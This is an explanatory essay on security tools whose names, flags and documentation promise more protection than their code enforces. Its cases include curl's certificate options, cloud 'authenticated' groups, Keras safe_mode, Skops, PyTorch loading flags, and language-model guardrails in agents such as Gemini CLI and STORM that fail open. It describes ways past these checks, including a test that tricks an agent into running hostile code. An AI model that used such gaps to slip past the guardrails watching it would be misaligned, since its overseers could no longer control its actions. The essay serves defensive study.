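# Safety tools whose interfaces promise protection the code does not provide

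## How software signals protection, and how the signal can be wrong

Many programs contain parts that are meant to stop something harmful, such as a virus scanner, a password check, or a setting that refuses to run code hidden in a downloaded file. Few of the people who rely on these parts read their code. They judge what the software will prevent by its interface, which is everything they can see without reading the code: function names, available settings, on-screen labels and messages, and documentation. The implied protection is what a reasonable user would infer from the interface that the software prevents, and the enforced protection is what the code prevents when it runs.

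An interface can signal protection that the code does not provide. A user who trusts this signal may be worse off than one offered no protection, because the second user knows to be careful. The problem is older than machine learning, but it has many opportunities to arise there, since practitioners routinely load files from strangers and give language models access to their computers. A model file stores the numbers a trained model learned and, in many formats, instructions for rebuilding the model. A model hub is a website where people publish and download such files. Hugging Face, one of the most popular, hosted over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined it in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. An AI agent is a program that calls a language model while it runs and acts on the replies, for instance by editing files or running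 commands.

### A ten-line example

In this invented example, a developer writes the following Python function to keep dangerous text away from a language model. The name `scanner` stands for any program that inspects text.

```python
def safe_ask(model, text, check=True):
    """While check is True, unsafe text never reaches the model."""
    if check:
        try:
            if scanner.is_unsafe(text):
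                return "Blocked."
        except Exception:
            pass
    reply = model(text)
    return reply
```

The function is a wrapper, which is code placed around another component, here the model, to add a check or change its behaviour. The `check` argument is a flag, a named setting that the caller passes in. Writing `check=True` in the first line makes True the default, so `safe_ask(model, text)` runs the check even though the caller has not set the flag. Developers call a check on the input, output or tool calls of a language model application a guardrail.

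The function has "safe" in its name, a `check` flag that is on by default, and a line of documentation containing the word "never". A user who has only these to go on would conclude that no text reaches the model without passing a check.

On an ordinary call that is true, provided the scanner classifies the text correctly. If the scanner finds the text unsafe, it returns True and the wrapper sends back "Blocked."

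Suppose the scanner was built for English and someone sends a message in Finnish. The scanner finds none of the patterns it looks for and returns False. The wrapper treats False as a clean result and passes the message on without crashing. The weakness is that `is_unsafe` can return only True or False, so it can't indicate that the message was never properly inspected.

Or suppose the scanner runs on another machine that is down. The call to `is_unsafe` raises an exception, Python's way of signalling an error. Line seven catches it, and line eight, `pass`, does nothing. Execution continues to line nine, and the model receives the text uninspected. The caller gets a normal reply, with no warning and no log entry. A company could run this wrapper for months with the scanner down and notice only that it never blocked anything, which would also happen if nobody had sent anything unsafe.

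Real flags have behaved much like this one. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, silently ignored `safe_mode=True` when loading files in an older format.

### Failing open, failing closed

The wrapper fails open, meaning that it lets a request through when its check cannot run. If line eight read `return "Blocked."`, the wrapper would fail closed, and an outage at the scanner would stop all traffic. That change would not fix the handling of the Finnish message. The scanner would need a third possible answer, and the wrapper would need a rule for handling it.

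MITRE, an American non-profit, lists failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-636*, covers products designed to respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available to them. According to MITRE, developers usually choose this design because they want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down, but at the least it gives administrators a false sense of security. The motive is understandable, because a developer who makes the wrapper fail closed will hear from angry users within minutes of an outage, while one who makes it fail open may never hear anything.

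A related fault is the silent fallback, in which a program switches to a less protected path without an error or a warning. In the catalogue entry's example, a network switch normally uses a table of addresses to send traffic only towards its intended recipient. An attacker who floods that table can make some switches broadcast all traffic to every connected device, including an eavesdropper's. The network keeps working, so its users have little reason to suspect anything.

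Faults like these are probably underrepresented in public records. The standard record is the CVE, a numbered public entry for a single software vulnerability. MITRE noted in 2008 that there were few CVEs for failing open by design because design problems are hard to fix and people rarely report them publicly. Most published cases came from implementation mistakes.

### Two principles from 1975

Computer scientists have had terms for much of this since 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for security. Two of them apply directly to the wrapper.

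Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access by default and grant it only under specified conditions, rather than allow access by default and specify whom to exclude. Designers will make mistakes, and one argument for the principle is that it makes those mistakes easier to notice. When a mechanism that works by granting permission is faulty, it tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, so the fault is soon found. A faulty mechanism that works by exclusion tends to admit someone it should keep out, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

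`safe_ask` lets every text through unless the scanner flags it, and a scanner that is down or unable to assess a text flags nothing. The opposite design is an allowlist, which permits only what is listed. A wrapper that accepted only texts in languages on an allowlist would have refused the Finnish message, and a Finnish user would have written in to ask why.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. Smith also renamed the principle "Deny by default". Massacci, of the University of Trento, points out that the reasoning assumes denied access is a safe state. That is generally true for a confidential file, but it may not be when a nurse cannot open a patient's drug chart. A designer could have a good reason to make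 the code fail open in such a setting, but that reason does not justify using the word "never" in the documentation.

The other principle is psychological acceptability. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. They added that users make fewer mistakes when their mental image of what they want to protect matches the mechanism. People often read the principle as a call for convenience, and `safe_ask` is very convenient, since the user need not type anything. But it doesn't match the user's mental image, because the user expects it to let nothing through until a check approves it, while the code lets everything through unless a check blocks it.

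### What maintainers undertake to defend

A security boundary is a line that software maintainers commit to defending, so any way across it counts as a flaw to be fixed. Microsoft publishes a list of the boundaries in Windows. One separates ordinary programs from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Another surrounds a type of sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files and network addresses a program can reach. When a researcher reports a way across one of these boundaries, and the flaw is severe enough, Microsoft says it intends to release a security update or guidance.

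The same document lists features that carry no such commitment, including User Account Control, the Windows prompt that asks whether to allow a program to make changes. Its stated goal is to prevent unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent, but the document lists "No" for whether Microsoft intends to fix bypasses. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* states that a way around the version shown to administrators, who only have to agree and don't enter a password, is not a vulnerability because the prompt is not a security boundary.

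Microsoft has a reasonable case for calling such features "defense-in-depth", meaning that they make an attack harder without claiming to stop it. An attacker generally needs some other way in before a bypass is useful. Microsoft has published this position, but in a policy document rather than in the prompt itself, so someone who clicks "No" will naturally assume that the action has been blocked.

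### Honest weakness

Two things resemble a gap between implied and enforced protection without being one.

A tool that promises protection its code does not provide is hard to distinguish from an imperfect check that states its error rate. Many guardrails for language models are themselves language models, asked to judge whether a text is safe. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls these neural guardrails and notes that they are probabilistic and cannot provide guarantees, unlike symbolic guardrails, which apply fixed rules. Their error rates can be high. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, on a public set of chat messages. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe.

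The guardrail catches only about half of what it should, but a developer who has seen those figures and installs it anyway isn't misled. If the developer then tells customers only that a guardrail protects the service, they may expect more protection than they get. The customers also can't check that the guardrail runs at all, which is the problem Jin and colleagues set out to solve. Their system runs the guardrail inside a sealed area of the hardware, which signs a statement identifying the exact code that produced a reply. In their tests, it detected every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the statement or the reply. They still warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, because a guardrail can run as intended and still miss something.

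The other look-alike is the openly insecure option. To load a model file, a program often has to rebuild program objects from it, a process called deserialization, and in some formats this can run code that the file contains. Digregorio and colleagues note that the developers of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, describe its SavedModel format as insecure for loading untrusted models. A user who loads a stranger's SavedModel takes a serious risk, but the developers have not told the user that it is safe. Whether a framework should offer such a format is a separate question.

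### Checks that are present and inadequate

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the invented wrapper is realistic. The study covers 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. For each place, an AI system that never saw the code worked out which checks the call needed, a second extracted the checks that the code contained, and human reviewers went over the results. The code checked something both before and after the call at 82% of the places, but only 5.3% of the places had every check they needed.

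Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, contains code very similar to the ten-line example. Users can switch on a component that uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model is supposed to output "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the component returns "allow". Five of its six possible exits let the action proceed. Two later guards would block the action if they received an error, but the component turns errors into ordinary approvals before they reach those guards.

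STORM, a research agent that writes articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." in reply. It then checks only whether the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. The same function rejects the topic if the call to the model crashes, so its developer had considered failure but overlooked unexpected answers.

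Weng and colleagues measured the code against what each call needed, not what users had been told, so many of the shortfalls misled nobody. Most were also harmless, since the researchers judged only 290 of the 1,697 gaps technically exploitable. They traced 114 of those to 60 distinct faults in which the missing check was part of the path of attack, and triggered 38 of the 60 in practice. Still, the study establishes that a check's presence, which is about all an interface can show, is poor evidence that the check is adequate.

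### Four questions

To find out whether a particular tool misled its users, one has to compare the words with the code, and then look at what the user saw when the two diverged. That comes down to four questions:

1. What did the name, flag, label or documentation say?
2. What would a reasonable user infer from it?
3. What did the code do, on ordinary input, on input it could not handle, and on failure?
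4. Did anything tell the user about the difference, at a time and place where it could help?

The second question is always a matter of judgement, and disputes between researchers and maintainers often depend on it. The others are mostly matters of record. Codewhale, a coding agent in the study by Weng and colleagues, is a fairly clear example. Its documentation called one feature "sandboxed", from which a user would infer that code written by the model could not touch the rest of the machine. But whenever a reply contained a certain marker, the program ran part of that reply as Python, without a sandbox and without first asking the user for approval. In one test, the researchers tried to trick a model into running hostile code this way. The model refused, but its explanation mentioned the marker, so Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation.

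## Two older cases: certificate checks and "authenticated users" in the cloud

Developers were misreading security settings in ordinary software long before anyone loaded model files from strangers. Some of the clearest cases involve familiar words. In the networking library curl, setting a check to "true" weakened it, and teams at Amazon and PayPal were among those who misread the setting. On two cloud platforms, "authenticated" users included people the owner didn't know.

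### What a certificate check achieves

Encryption alone does not establish who is at the other end of a connection. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi could answer in place of a bank's server, read everything the program sends, and forward it to the real bank so that nobody notices. To guard against this, a server presents a certificate, which ties a cryptographic key to a name such as bank.example. Before sending anything private, the program should check that a certificate authority it trusts has vouched for the certificate, and that the name in the certificate matches the server it is trying to reach. The first check rejects certificates that attackers sign themselves with the bank's name on them. The second is needed because attackers can get a genuine certificate for a domain of their own, which passes the first check.

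### Three bad certificates

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, tested whether programs other than web browsers made these checks when using SSL, the protocol now known as TLS. They tampered with address lookups on their test network, so that programs trying to reach a real server reached the researchers' server instead. It offered three kinds of certificate:

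- one that the researchers had signed themselves, with the right name
- one that they had signed themselves, with the wrong name
- a genuine one from a trusted authority, for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us

A program that makes both checks refuses all three certificates. One that accepts the first isn't checking who signed it, and one that accepts the third isn't comparing names. Whenever a program connected anyway, the researchers read its source code or reverse-engineered it to find out why.

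Many of the programs that failed handled money. Online shops used Amazon's Flexible Payments library to send customers' payment details to Amazon, and both its PHP and Java versions were vulnerable. So were five PayPal libraries. Among cloud tools, Amazon's Java library for managing rented servers failed. Apache Libcloud also failed because it compared names so loosely that it accepted oogle.com for google.com. The Rackspace app for iPhones and iPads relied on a component in which certificate checks were off by default, and the app never displayed the switch to turn them on.

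The paper documents these faults in software whose developers had every reason to check certificates correctly, but it gives no overall failure rate, so it can't show how common they were. The SSL libraries were mostly correct, and the faults usually came from how other programs used them.

### Setting curl's check to "true"

Programs use libcurl, the library version of curl, to fetch data from servers. Its `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` option turns on or off the check of the certificate's signatures, and `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls the comparison of names. In 2012, setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to 0 turned the comparison off, and setting it to 2 turned it on. According to the manual, 1 checked only that the certificate contained a name, whatever that name was. By default, libcurl made both checks in full.

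Amazon's PHP library set the options like this:

```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

PHP turned `true` into the number 1 before passing it to libcurl, so the second line replaced the safe default with the weaker setting, even though a reader would infer that both checks were on. Ordinary connections still worked, and the developers saw no error. An attacker still needed a certificate from a trusted authority, but it could be for an unrelated domain.

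The library would have been safe if Amazon's developers had left the second line out. Google's payment module for the osCommerce shopping cart left it out and passed. Amazon made the same mistake in a utility that shops used to confirm that a "payment received" message had come from Amazon. According to Georgiev and colleagues, the mistake in this utility could let a customer take goods without paying.

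An earlier version of PayPal's Payments Standard library had switched both checks off. On 27 April 2012, PayPal tried to fix this known weakness by releasing a version that set both to `TRUE`, which restored the signature check but left the name check broken. The PayPal Invoicing library had the same fault.

### A blank field in Java

In Java's SSL library, a text field naming the kind of connection determined how names were compared. If the field contained "HTTPS" or "LDAP", the library used the rules for that protocol. Any other text, such as a misspelling, raised an exception, which stopped the connection. If the field was blank, the library skipped the comparison and let the connection continue without an error or a warning.

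Java's ready-made classes for web connections avoided the problem by setting the field to "HTTPS" themselves, but the lower-level `SSLSocketFactory` left it blank. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that Java's designers did this deliberately, so that developers of other protocols could reuse the signature check and supply their own rules for names. That is a sensible goal, but the API documentation didn't explain the blank field, and the warning was deep inside a separate reference guide.

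The fault then spread to software built on `SSLSocketFactory`. Version 3 of Apache HttpClient, a popular library for web connections, used `SSLSocketFactory` and did not check names itself. Other frameworks used HttpClient, and Amazon's server-management library used one of those frameworks. A developer using Amazon's library could hardly have known that the field existed. HttpClient gained a name check in version 4, but some frameworks still came with version 3 several years later.

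Java's maintainers have since changed some defaults. According to OpenJDK's *JDK 26 Release Notes*, one type of encrypted connection, which Java programs use to call each other's functions remotely, now compares names by default, and some connections that used to work may fail. Oracle's *Java Secure Socket Extension (JSSE) Reference Guide* still tells developers who use low-level sockets to check the other side's credentials themselves before sending any data.

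### How curl changed the meaning of 1

curl's documentation lists three successive treatments of the value 1:

| curl version | Effect of setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to 1 |
|---|---|
| 7.28.0 and earlier | A debugging mode, which could let a mismatched name through |
| 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 | An error, with the existing setting left unchanged |
| 7.66.0 and later | The same as 2, a full comparison of names |

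Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, came across the paper on 24 October 2012 and announced version 7.28.1 on 20 November. The day after the paper surfaced, Horowitz (2012), a member of curl's mailing list, suggested the simplest repair, which was to make 1 work like 2 straight away. Curl instead made 1 an error, which gave developers a chance to notice the mistake. Stenberg explained why in a blog post, daniel.haxx.se's *Using APIs without reading docs* (2014). Many computers still had old copies of libcurl, so if new copies had quietly accepted 1, developers would have kept writing it, and their programs would have been insecure on any machine with an old copy.

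Alessandro Ghedini, who maintained curl for the Linux distribution Debian, was reluctant to upload a version that was sure to break some programs. Someone replied on curl's mailing list (2012) that a program that broke probably had a security problem already, and that they did not want to run an application that was insecure "where claimed otherwise".

In December, the user blueness (2012) reported to PHP's developers that web pages were arriving with their first characters missing. The cause was a PHP function that set several curl options in a row and stopped at the first error. Setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to 1 caused an error, so every option after it in the list was lost. In this case, one of the lost options told curl to include the page's headers, and the program cut off the start of the page where it expected them. The missing characters had no obvious connection to certificates.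 The fix that PHP's developers committed on 22 December changed 1 to 2 and displayed a notice when PHP ran with a new version of libcurl. With an old version, PHP still passed on the 1 but warned that the value was deprecated.

The last step came with version 7.66.0 on 11 September 2019, when the library began to treat the value 1 as 2, according to curl's *Changes in 7.66.0* (2019). A comment beside the new code in curl's source reads, "Obviously people are not reading documentation".

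In 2025, version 8.16.0 logged the message "unsupported argument 2, treated as 1" when a program set the option to 2, the value that the manual had recommended all along. The name check still ran, and Stenberg (2025) removed the message in a patch dated 14 September.

### "Read the manual"

Stenberg answered the paper angrily in a blog post of 25 October, daniel.haxx.se's *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012). He complained that the researchers had called the interface "almost perversely bad" without first emailing the project. He said the option had worked this way for over ten years without objections, and that the examples of misuse all came from PHP, whose developers could have made it refuse `true`. In the 2014 post he added that the manual listed the accepted values and that none of libcurl's numerical options was a true-or-false setting. He also argued that the default was safe,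 so a developer who wanted the full check had no reason to touch the option. Horowitz's short answer to the paper was "RTFM", a rude abbreviation for "read the manual".

The point about the default is a good one, because the default protected everyone who left the setting alone and Java's blank field did not. The ten years without complaints are weaker evidence because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, people seldom notice a check that wrongly lets things through.

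The manual was also wrong. Oscar Koeroo read curl's code for seven of the TLS libraries it can use and reported the results to curl's mailing list (2012). With NSS, the value 1 gave the full check. With GnuTLS, curl logged a mismatched name and connected anyway. With OpenSSL, it rejected a mismatch if the certificate used the newer field for alternative names, but accepted one if the certificate had only the older "common name" field. Koeroo noted that the newer field had long been normal, which narrows the flaw that Georgiev and colleagues described, but attackers choose which certificate to present and could use one without that field.

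curl ignored `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` for three of the seven libraries. One of these, axTLS, left name comparison to the calling program, and curl did not do it. A developer who had read the manual and set the option to 2 therefore got no name check with axTLS. Stenberg (2012) accepted on the list that most versions did not treat the value 1 as documented, but thought the detail made little difference. He took the inconsistency as another reason to drop the value. According to curl's current documentation, all the TLS libraries now support the option.

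In March 2019, a user called hanno (2019) pointed out that PHP's documentation was also out of date. It still described a value of 1 as checking that a name existed, more than six years after curl had dropped that behaviour.

Only a few experienced teams are confirmed to have misread the option. Georgiev and colleagues document the mistake in three payment libraries from two companies. Ghedini's quick search of Debian's packages, which Stenberg (2012) quotes, found perhaps five or six that set the value to 1. However, Ghedini's message names the neighbouring option, and the search had not yet covered programs that use curl through PHP. These figures don't show that most developers got it wrong. But Amazon and PayPal both had a great deal to lose, and PayPal's team made the mistake while working on this very check. Both teams most likely wrote `true` because the option looks as if it takes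 `true`.

A clear name and a clear warning would not have solved everything. Python's documentation warned in a bright pink box that its `urllib` library did not check certificates, yet a Mozilla project used the closely related `urllib2` to connect to PayPal. Almost all the payment modules that came with four popular shopping carts switched the checks off. In *disabling cert checks* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), Stenberg reports that a GitHub search that February for code setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` to `FALSE` found about 140,000 matching repositories, and a search for the same option set to 0 gave 153,000 more matches. Some of these will be harmless, for instance because the program verifies the certificate in another way. But this option is a simple on-off switch, so developers who turned it off can't blame a confusing number.

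Stenberg is therefore probably right that curl's interface did not cause most missing certificate checks. Many developers knowingly turned the checks off, which misled their customers into thinking they had a secure connection. But the interface best explains the mistakes at Amazon and PayPal, where the developers themselves were misled. Stenberg has conceded part of this. He wrote in 2014 that some of curl's options would get different names today, and in 2025 that the old behaviour of the value 1 was "a silly mode to offer".

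### "Authenticated users" in the cloud

The second case involves a misleading name rather than a hidden conversion of values. Amazon S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps files in containers called buckets. An owner could share a bucket with ready-made groups, including one called "Authenticated Users". Many people would take that to mean users whom the owner had authenticated, such as a company's own staff, but it meant anyone with an AWS account, which anyone can open. S3 did refuse anonymous requests, so the check was real, but it kept out very few of the people an owner would want to keep out.

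A built-in group in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) had much the same problem. Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs on a cluster of machines, and GKE is Google's hosted version. Administrators control access by giving roles to users or groups. The group `system:authenticated` contains everyone whose identity the cluster has verified. If a company runs its own cluster and connects it only to its staff directory, the group contains only staff. But GKE accepts Google accounts, so its version of the group includes anyone with a Gmail address. In 2024, the security company Orca reported that administrators had given this group powerful roles, apparently without realising how many people it covered. Experience gave them little protection, because their understanding of the group could have been correct for years on other clusters.

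Amazon and Google could also reply that they had documented the behaviour, and with better reason than curl, because their groups did work as described. But "authenticated" means only that somebody has verified who a user is. An owner deciding whether to share a file also needs to know who did the verifying and whom that verifier would accept.

Both companies have since changed their products as well as their documentation. Amazon now states in its control panel that the S3 group includes anyone with an AWS account. New buckets also block public access by default, so sharing one with the group has no effect unless the owner first removes the block. Newer versions of GKE reject attempts to give `system:authenticated` the `cluster-admin` role, which gives complete control of a cluster. An administrator can still give the group lesser roles, including some that let members read the passwords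 and keys stored in the cluster.

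## Flags for loading model files safely: Keras, Skops, PyTorch and vLLM

Developers at Amazon and PayPal weakened curl's hostname check by setting it to `true`, because they misread the setting. With machine learning libraries, the user often picks the right setting, but the library either fails to apply it or uses it to block only some of the ways a file can do harm.

### How loading a model can run code

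Some model formats store only the learned numbers, called weights, and the user supplies the structure, such as the number of layers and what each one computes, as Python code. Other formats store both, so a single function call can restore the whole model. Digregorio and colleagues call these formats self-contained. They are more convenient but also more dangerous, because the file determines what the program builds.

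The traditional way to save a model is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of those instructions make Python call a function that the file names. Pickle relies on these calls to restore objects of almost any type. But a stranger's file can name a function that deletes documents or starts another program, and Python will call it during loading, before the user has done anything with the model.

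Keras's current format, the `.keras` file, was supposed to be safer. It is a ZIP archive that describes the model in JSON, a plain-text format for lists and named values. A layer looks roughly like this:

```json
{"module": "keras.layers", "class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 64}}
```

To load this text, Keras looks up `Dense` in the module `keras.layers` and calls it with the value 64. The text does nothing by itself, but loading it triggers a call, much as with pickle. The danger depends on which names the loader will look up.

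A `.keras` file can also contain ordinary code. Developers can use a short Python function as a layer, called a Lambda layer. Keras saves the function as bytecode, the compiled form that Python runs, and turns it back into a working function when it loads the file.

### What Keras told its users

Keras added its `safe_mode` flag in version 2.13, with a default of True. Earlier versions would run the code in a Lambda layer from anyone's file, a weakness recorded as CVE-2024-3660. The documentation describes the flag as "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization" and says that loading an object with `safe_mode=False` could trigger arbitrary code execution. It also says the flag applies only to "the Keras v3 model format", meaning `.keras` files.

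The first sentence covers only Lambda layers, but someone who reads that False allows arbitrary code execution will naturally infer that True prevents it. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces the error message that Keras shows when the flag blocks a Lambda layer. The message suggests switching the flag off if the user trusts the source of the model. A user could also reasonably conclude from this that they don't need to trust the source when the flag is on.

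### Closing one route at a time

Digregorio and colleagues read the code of Keras and Skops, a library for sharing models built with scikit-learn, and found three vulnerabilities in each. All six let a model file run arbitrary code. The lack of any earlier CVE for `safe_mode` was weak evidence of its quality. In February 2024, someone had reported to a bug bounty platform that Keras allowed pickle when loading weights from one rarely used type of file. The platform appears to have rejected the report. Keras's developers fixed the problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory.

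In the first of the three Keras flaws, CVE-2025-1550, the loader let the JSON name ordinary Python functions from outside Keras as layers, including functions that start other programs. `safe_mode` looked for embedded bytecode, and a file that named such a function didn't need any, so `safe_mode` did not block it. Version 3.9, released in March 2025, restricted imports to an allowlist of a few trusted packages, mostly Keras itself.

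An allowlist was the right kind of repair by Saltzer and Schroeder's standards, but this one listed whole packages, and Keras contains many functions unrelated to layers. Andrey Polkovnichenko, a researcher at the software company JFrog, found that a model file could use Keras's download function to write a file wherever the attacker chose. According to OSV, overwriting the right file could let an attacker take control of the machine. Keras 3.11.0 fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-8747.

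Digregorio and colleagues had independently reported the same weakness. They also showed that a model file could make Keras call an internal function that turned safe mode off during loading, even when the user's script set `safe_mode=True`. The rest of the file then loaded without safe mode's restrictions. This vulnerability became CVE-2025-9906. Keras's developers responded by checking the type of each object the loader fetched, as well as the package it came from, and by blocking several internal functions by name.

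In all these cases, the flag did block Lambda layers that contained bytecode, as the first sentence of its documentation describes, but the attackers bypassed it.

### The flag that Keras never passed on

CVE-2025-9905 was much simpler. Before `.keras` files, Keras saved complete models in a format called HDF5, with names ending in `.h5` or `.hdf5`. Many people still use these files, and the same `load_model` function opens them. The relevant code worked like this, with some names changed for clarity:

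```python
def load_model(filepath, custom_objects=None, compile=True, safe_mode=True):
    ...
    if is_old_format(filepath):
        return load_old_format(filepath, custom_objects, compile)
```

The first line accepts `safe_mode`, but the last line doesn't pass it to the older loading routine. That routine had no check of its own, so it rebuilt Lambda layers and their code without restriction. Setting `safe_mode=True`, or leaving it at that default, had the same result as setting it to False. An attacker needed only an ordinary Lambda layer in an old-format file.

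Keras showed no error or warning about the flag. Digregorio and colleagues mention that Keras 3 does warn users that HDF5 is a legacy format, but "legacy" suggests an old format, not a security setting that has stopped working.

Keras's documentation did say that the flag applied only to the newer format, so its developers could have defended the behaviour as documented, as Stenberg did for curl. The reporter acknowledged this in the advisory, OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), but still considered the behaviour misleading. The reporter informally asked several colleagues, all security researchers who regularly competed in the finals of DEF CON, a major hacking conference, what they would expect from loading an `.h5` file with `safe_mode=True`. None of them expected Keras to ignore the flag silently, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small and came from one person's circle,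 but these researchers were better placed than most users to spot the problem.

The documentation's phrase "only applicable to" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Keras ignores the flag for other formats, or that it refuses to load them when the flag is set. Many people would expect a refusal from a security setting. The reporter suggested one, with an error explaining that the old format did not support `safe_mode` and that loading such files was risky.

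### Google declines and Keras repairs

The researchers first reported the flaw to Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for projects connected with the company. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In the correspondence that Digregorio and colleagues published, the team explained that, while considering the previous flaw, it had decided `safe_mode` was not reliable enough to keep treating as a security boundary. It advised against relying on the flag for that level of protection and said `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

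Microsoft takes a similar position on User Account Control, but it lists its security boundaries in a public document. Google had explained its new view in private messages to people who already knew the flag was broken. Users still had the old name and documentation, and the public record of CVEs for earlier bypasses would suggest to them that somebody was defending the flag.

Google's security team had said that it did not speak for the Keras developers and that they might disagree. The developers did disagree, and they fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 after the researchers contacted them through GitHub. Instead of adding the error proposed in the report, they passed the flag to the older loader and applied the newer format's restrictions there too. Google then issued the CVE, even though its security team had declined to treat the report as something to fix.

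The repair was more useful than an error would have been, because people could keep loading harmless old files with the check in place. But it helps only people who install it. Digregorio and colleagues looked at downloads in the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0, which included the security fixes. Version 3.9.0 was downloaded most, but the next two were 2.15.0 and 2.13.1, both from 2023, with about 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. The researchers say this suggests slow adoption but doesn't prove it.

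### Later flaws in the same flag

HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) describes another problem with a model loaded under `safe_mode=True`. The company reported it on 30 July 2025, and Keras's developers published a fix two weeks later.

In version 3.13.0, a `.keras` file could make Keras load a separate model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format, even with the flag on. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), the attacker's code then executed when the user ran the model, not during loading. Users are warned that SavedModel is insecure, but here Keras loaded it through a format presented as safe.

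Some Keras functions, such as those that copy a model or rebuild a single layer, can run outside the normal loading process. `safe_mode` could then be `None`, which in Python usually means that nobody has set it. The security company Corgea found that in versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, the check raised an error only if `safe_mode` counted as true. Python counts `None` as false, so the check failed open, treating an unset `safe_mode` as if the user had deliberately switched the protection off.

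This flaw, CVE-2026-12481, became public in July 2026. Version 3.15.0 reverses the logic, so Keras applies the check unless someone explicitly set the flag to False. The new code includes a comment that it "fails closed".

### Skops: approving one name and running another

Skops requires more of its users than Keras does. Hugging Face introduced it in 2022 as a safer way to share scikit-learn models, which people usually save with pickle or joblib, a library that relies on pickle. The documentation calls this "secure persistence" but warns that the library is still under development and may have unresolved security problems.

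A Skops file describes the model in JSON, and the library trusts only certain types of object by default. A user calls `get_untrusted_types()` to list the other types in the file, reviews them, and passes the names they approve to the loading function. Loading fails if the file contains any other type. In principle, this is a strong design because it combines an allowlist with human review.

The names on the list did not have to match what Skops ran. Some entries in the file gave access to a method, a function belonging to an object. For these, Skops showed the user a class name from the file, but the loader ignored that name and took the method from a separate, unchecked field. Digregorio and colleagues built a file that made Skops ask the user to approve `builtins.int`, Python's type for whole numbers. Approving it gave the file access to functions that can run any code. The flaw was assigned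 CVE-2025-54413.

In CVE-2025-54412, the mismatch affected entries that called functions from Python's `operator` module, which contains basic operations such as addition but also a function that calls other functions. Skops checked a two-part name, then ignored the first part when it ran the code. A user could therefore approve something that looked like part of a scikit-learn model but was quite different.

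These two flaws are in one respect worse than a missing warning. Users of Skops were told to protect themselves by reading the list, but the attacker had written its labels, so reading every entry carefully was no more informative than skimming. Despite its own scanners, Hugging Face also labelled both test files "Safe". Skops's maintainers worked with the researchers on version 0.12.0, which requires the displayed names to match the real objects and includes the method name in what the user must approve.

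The third flaw, CVE-2025-54886, bypassed the list. Skops can generate a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits, and may load the model to do so. It applied the usual checks to genuine Skops files, but if a file was not a ZIP archive, it silently switched to joblib, which can run code from the file. Skops chose the loader based on the file's contents, so even a file ending in `.skops` could be loaded without the checks. The user would have had no reason to think that generating documentation could run code.

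Version 0.13.0 removed this silent fallback. Skops now uses joblib for a model card only if the user sets the `allow_pickle` argument. In an older Skops flaw, CVE-2024-37065, setting `trusted=True` skipped the review, and some of Skops's own tools set it on the user's behalf.

### PyTorch and NumPy change their defaults

PyTorch, a widely used neural network framework, takes a narrower approach. It saves models with pickle, but setting the `weights_only` flag to True in `torch.load` makes it read the file with a restricted version of pickle. This version rebuilds only arrays of numbers and a few basic types, and blocks all other imports. The user has to get the model's structure from somewhere else. Digregorio and colleagues point out that this moves part of the risk, because a user who downloads the Python code defining that structure from the same untrusted source is no safer than before.

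In April 2025, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) reported that PyTorch's documentation treated `weights_only=True` as safe, but that the researcher Ji'an Zhou had found a way to run code through it. The flag's name describes what it lets through and doesn't mention safety, so the false assurance came from PyTorch's security page and most directly misled the people who followed its advice. The flaw (OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, 2025) affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. The public advisory gives almost no technical detail, so it is hard to judge whether the fault was a small mistake or a weakness in the design.

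PyTorch 2.6 also changed the default for `weights_only` from False to True. Until then, calling `torch.load` without setting the flag allowed unrestricted unpickling, so the flag protected only people who already knew they needed it. The change stopped some existing programs from loading files that contained whole models. Their users saw an error and had to decide whether they trusted the source. This was annoying, but Saltzer and Schroeder expected safe defaults to fail this way, by refusing access.

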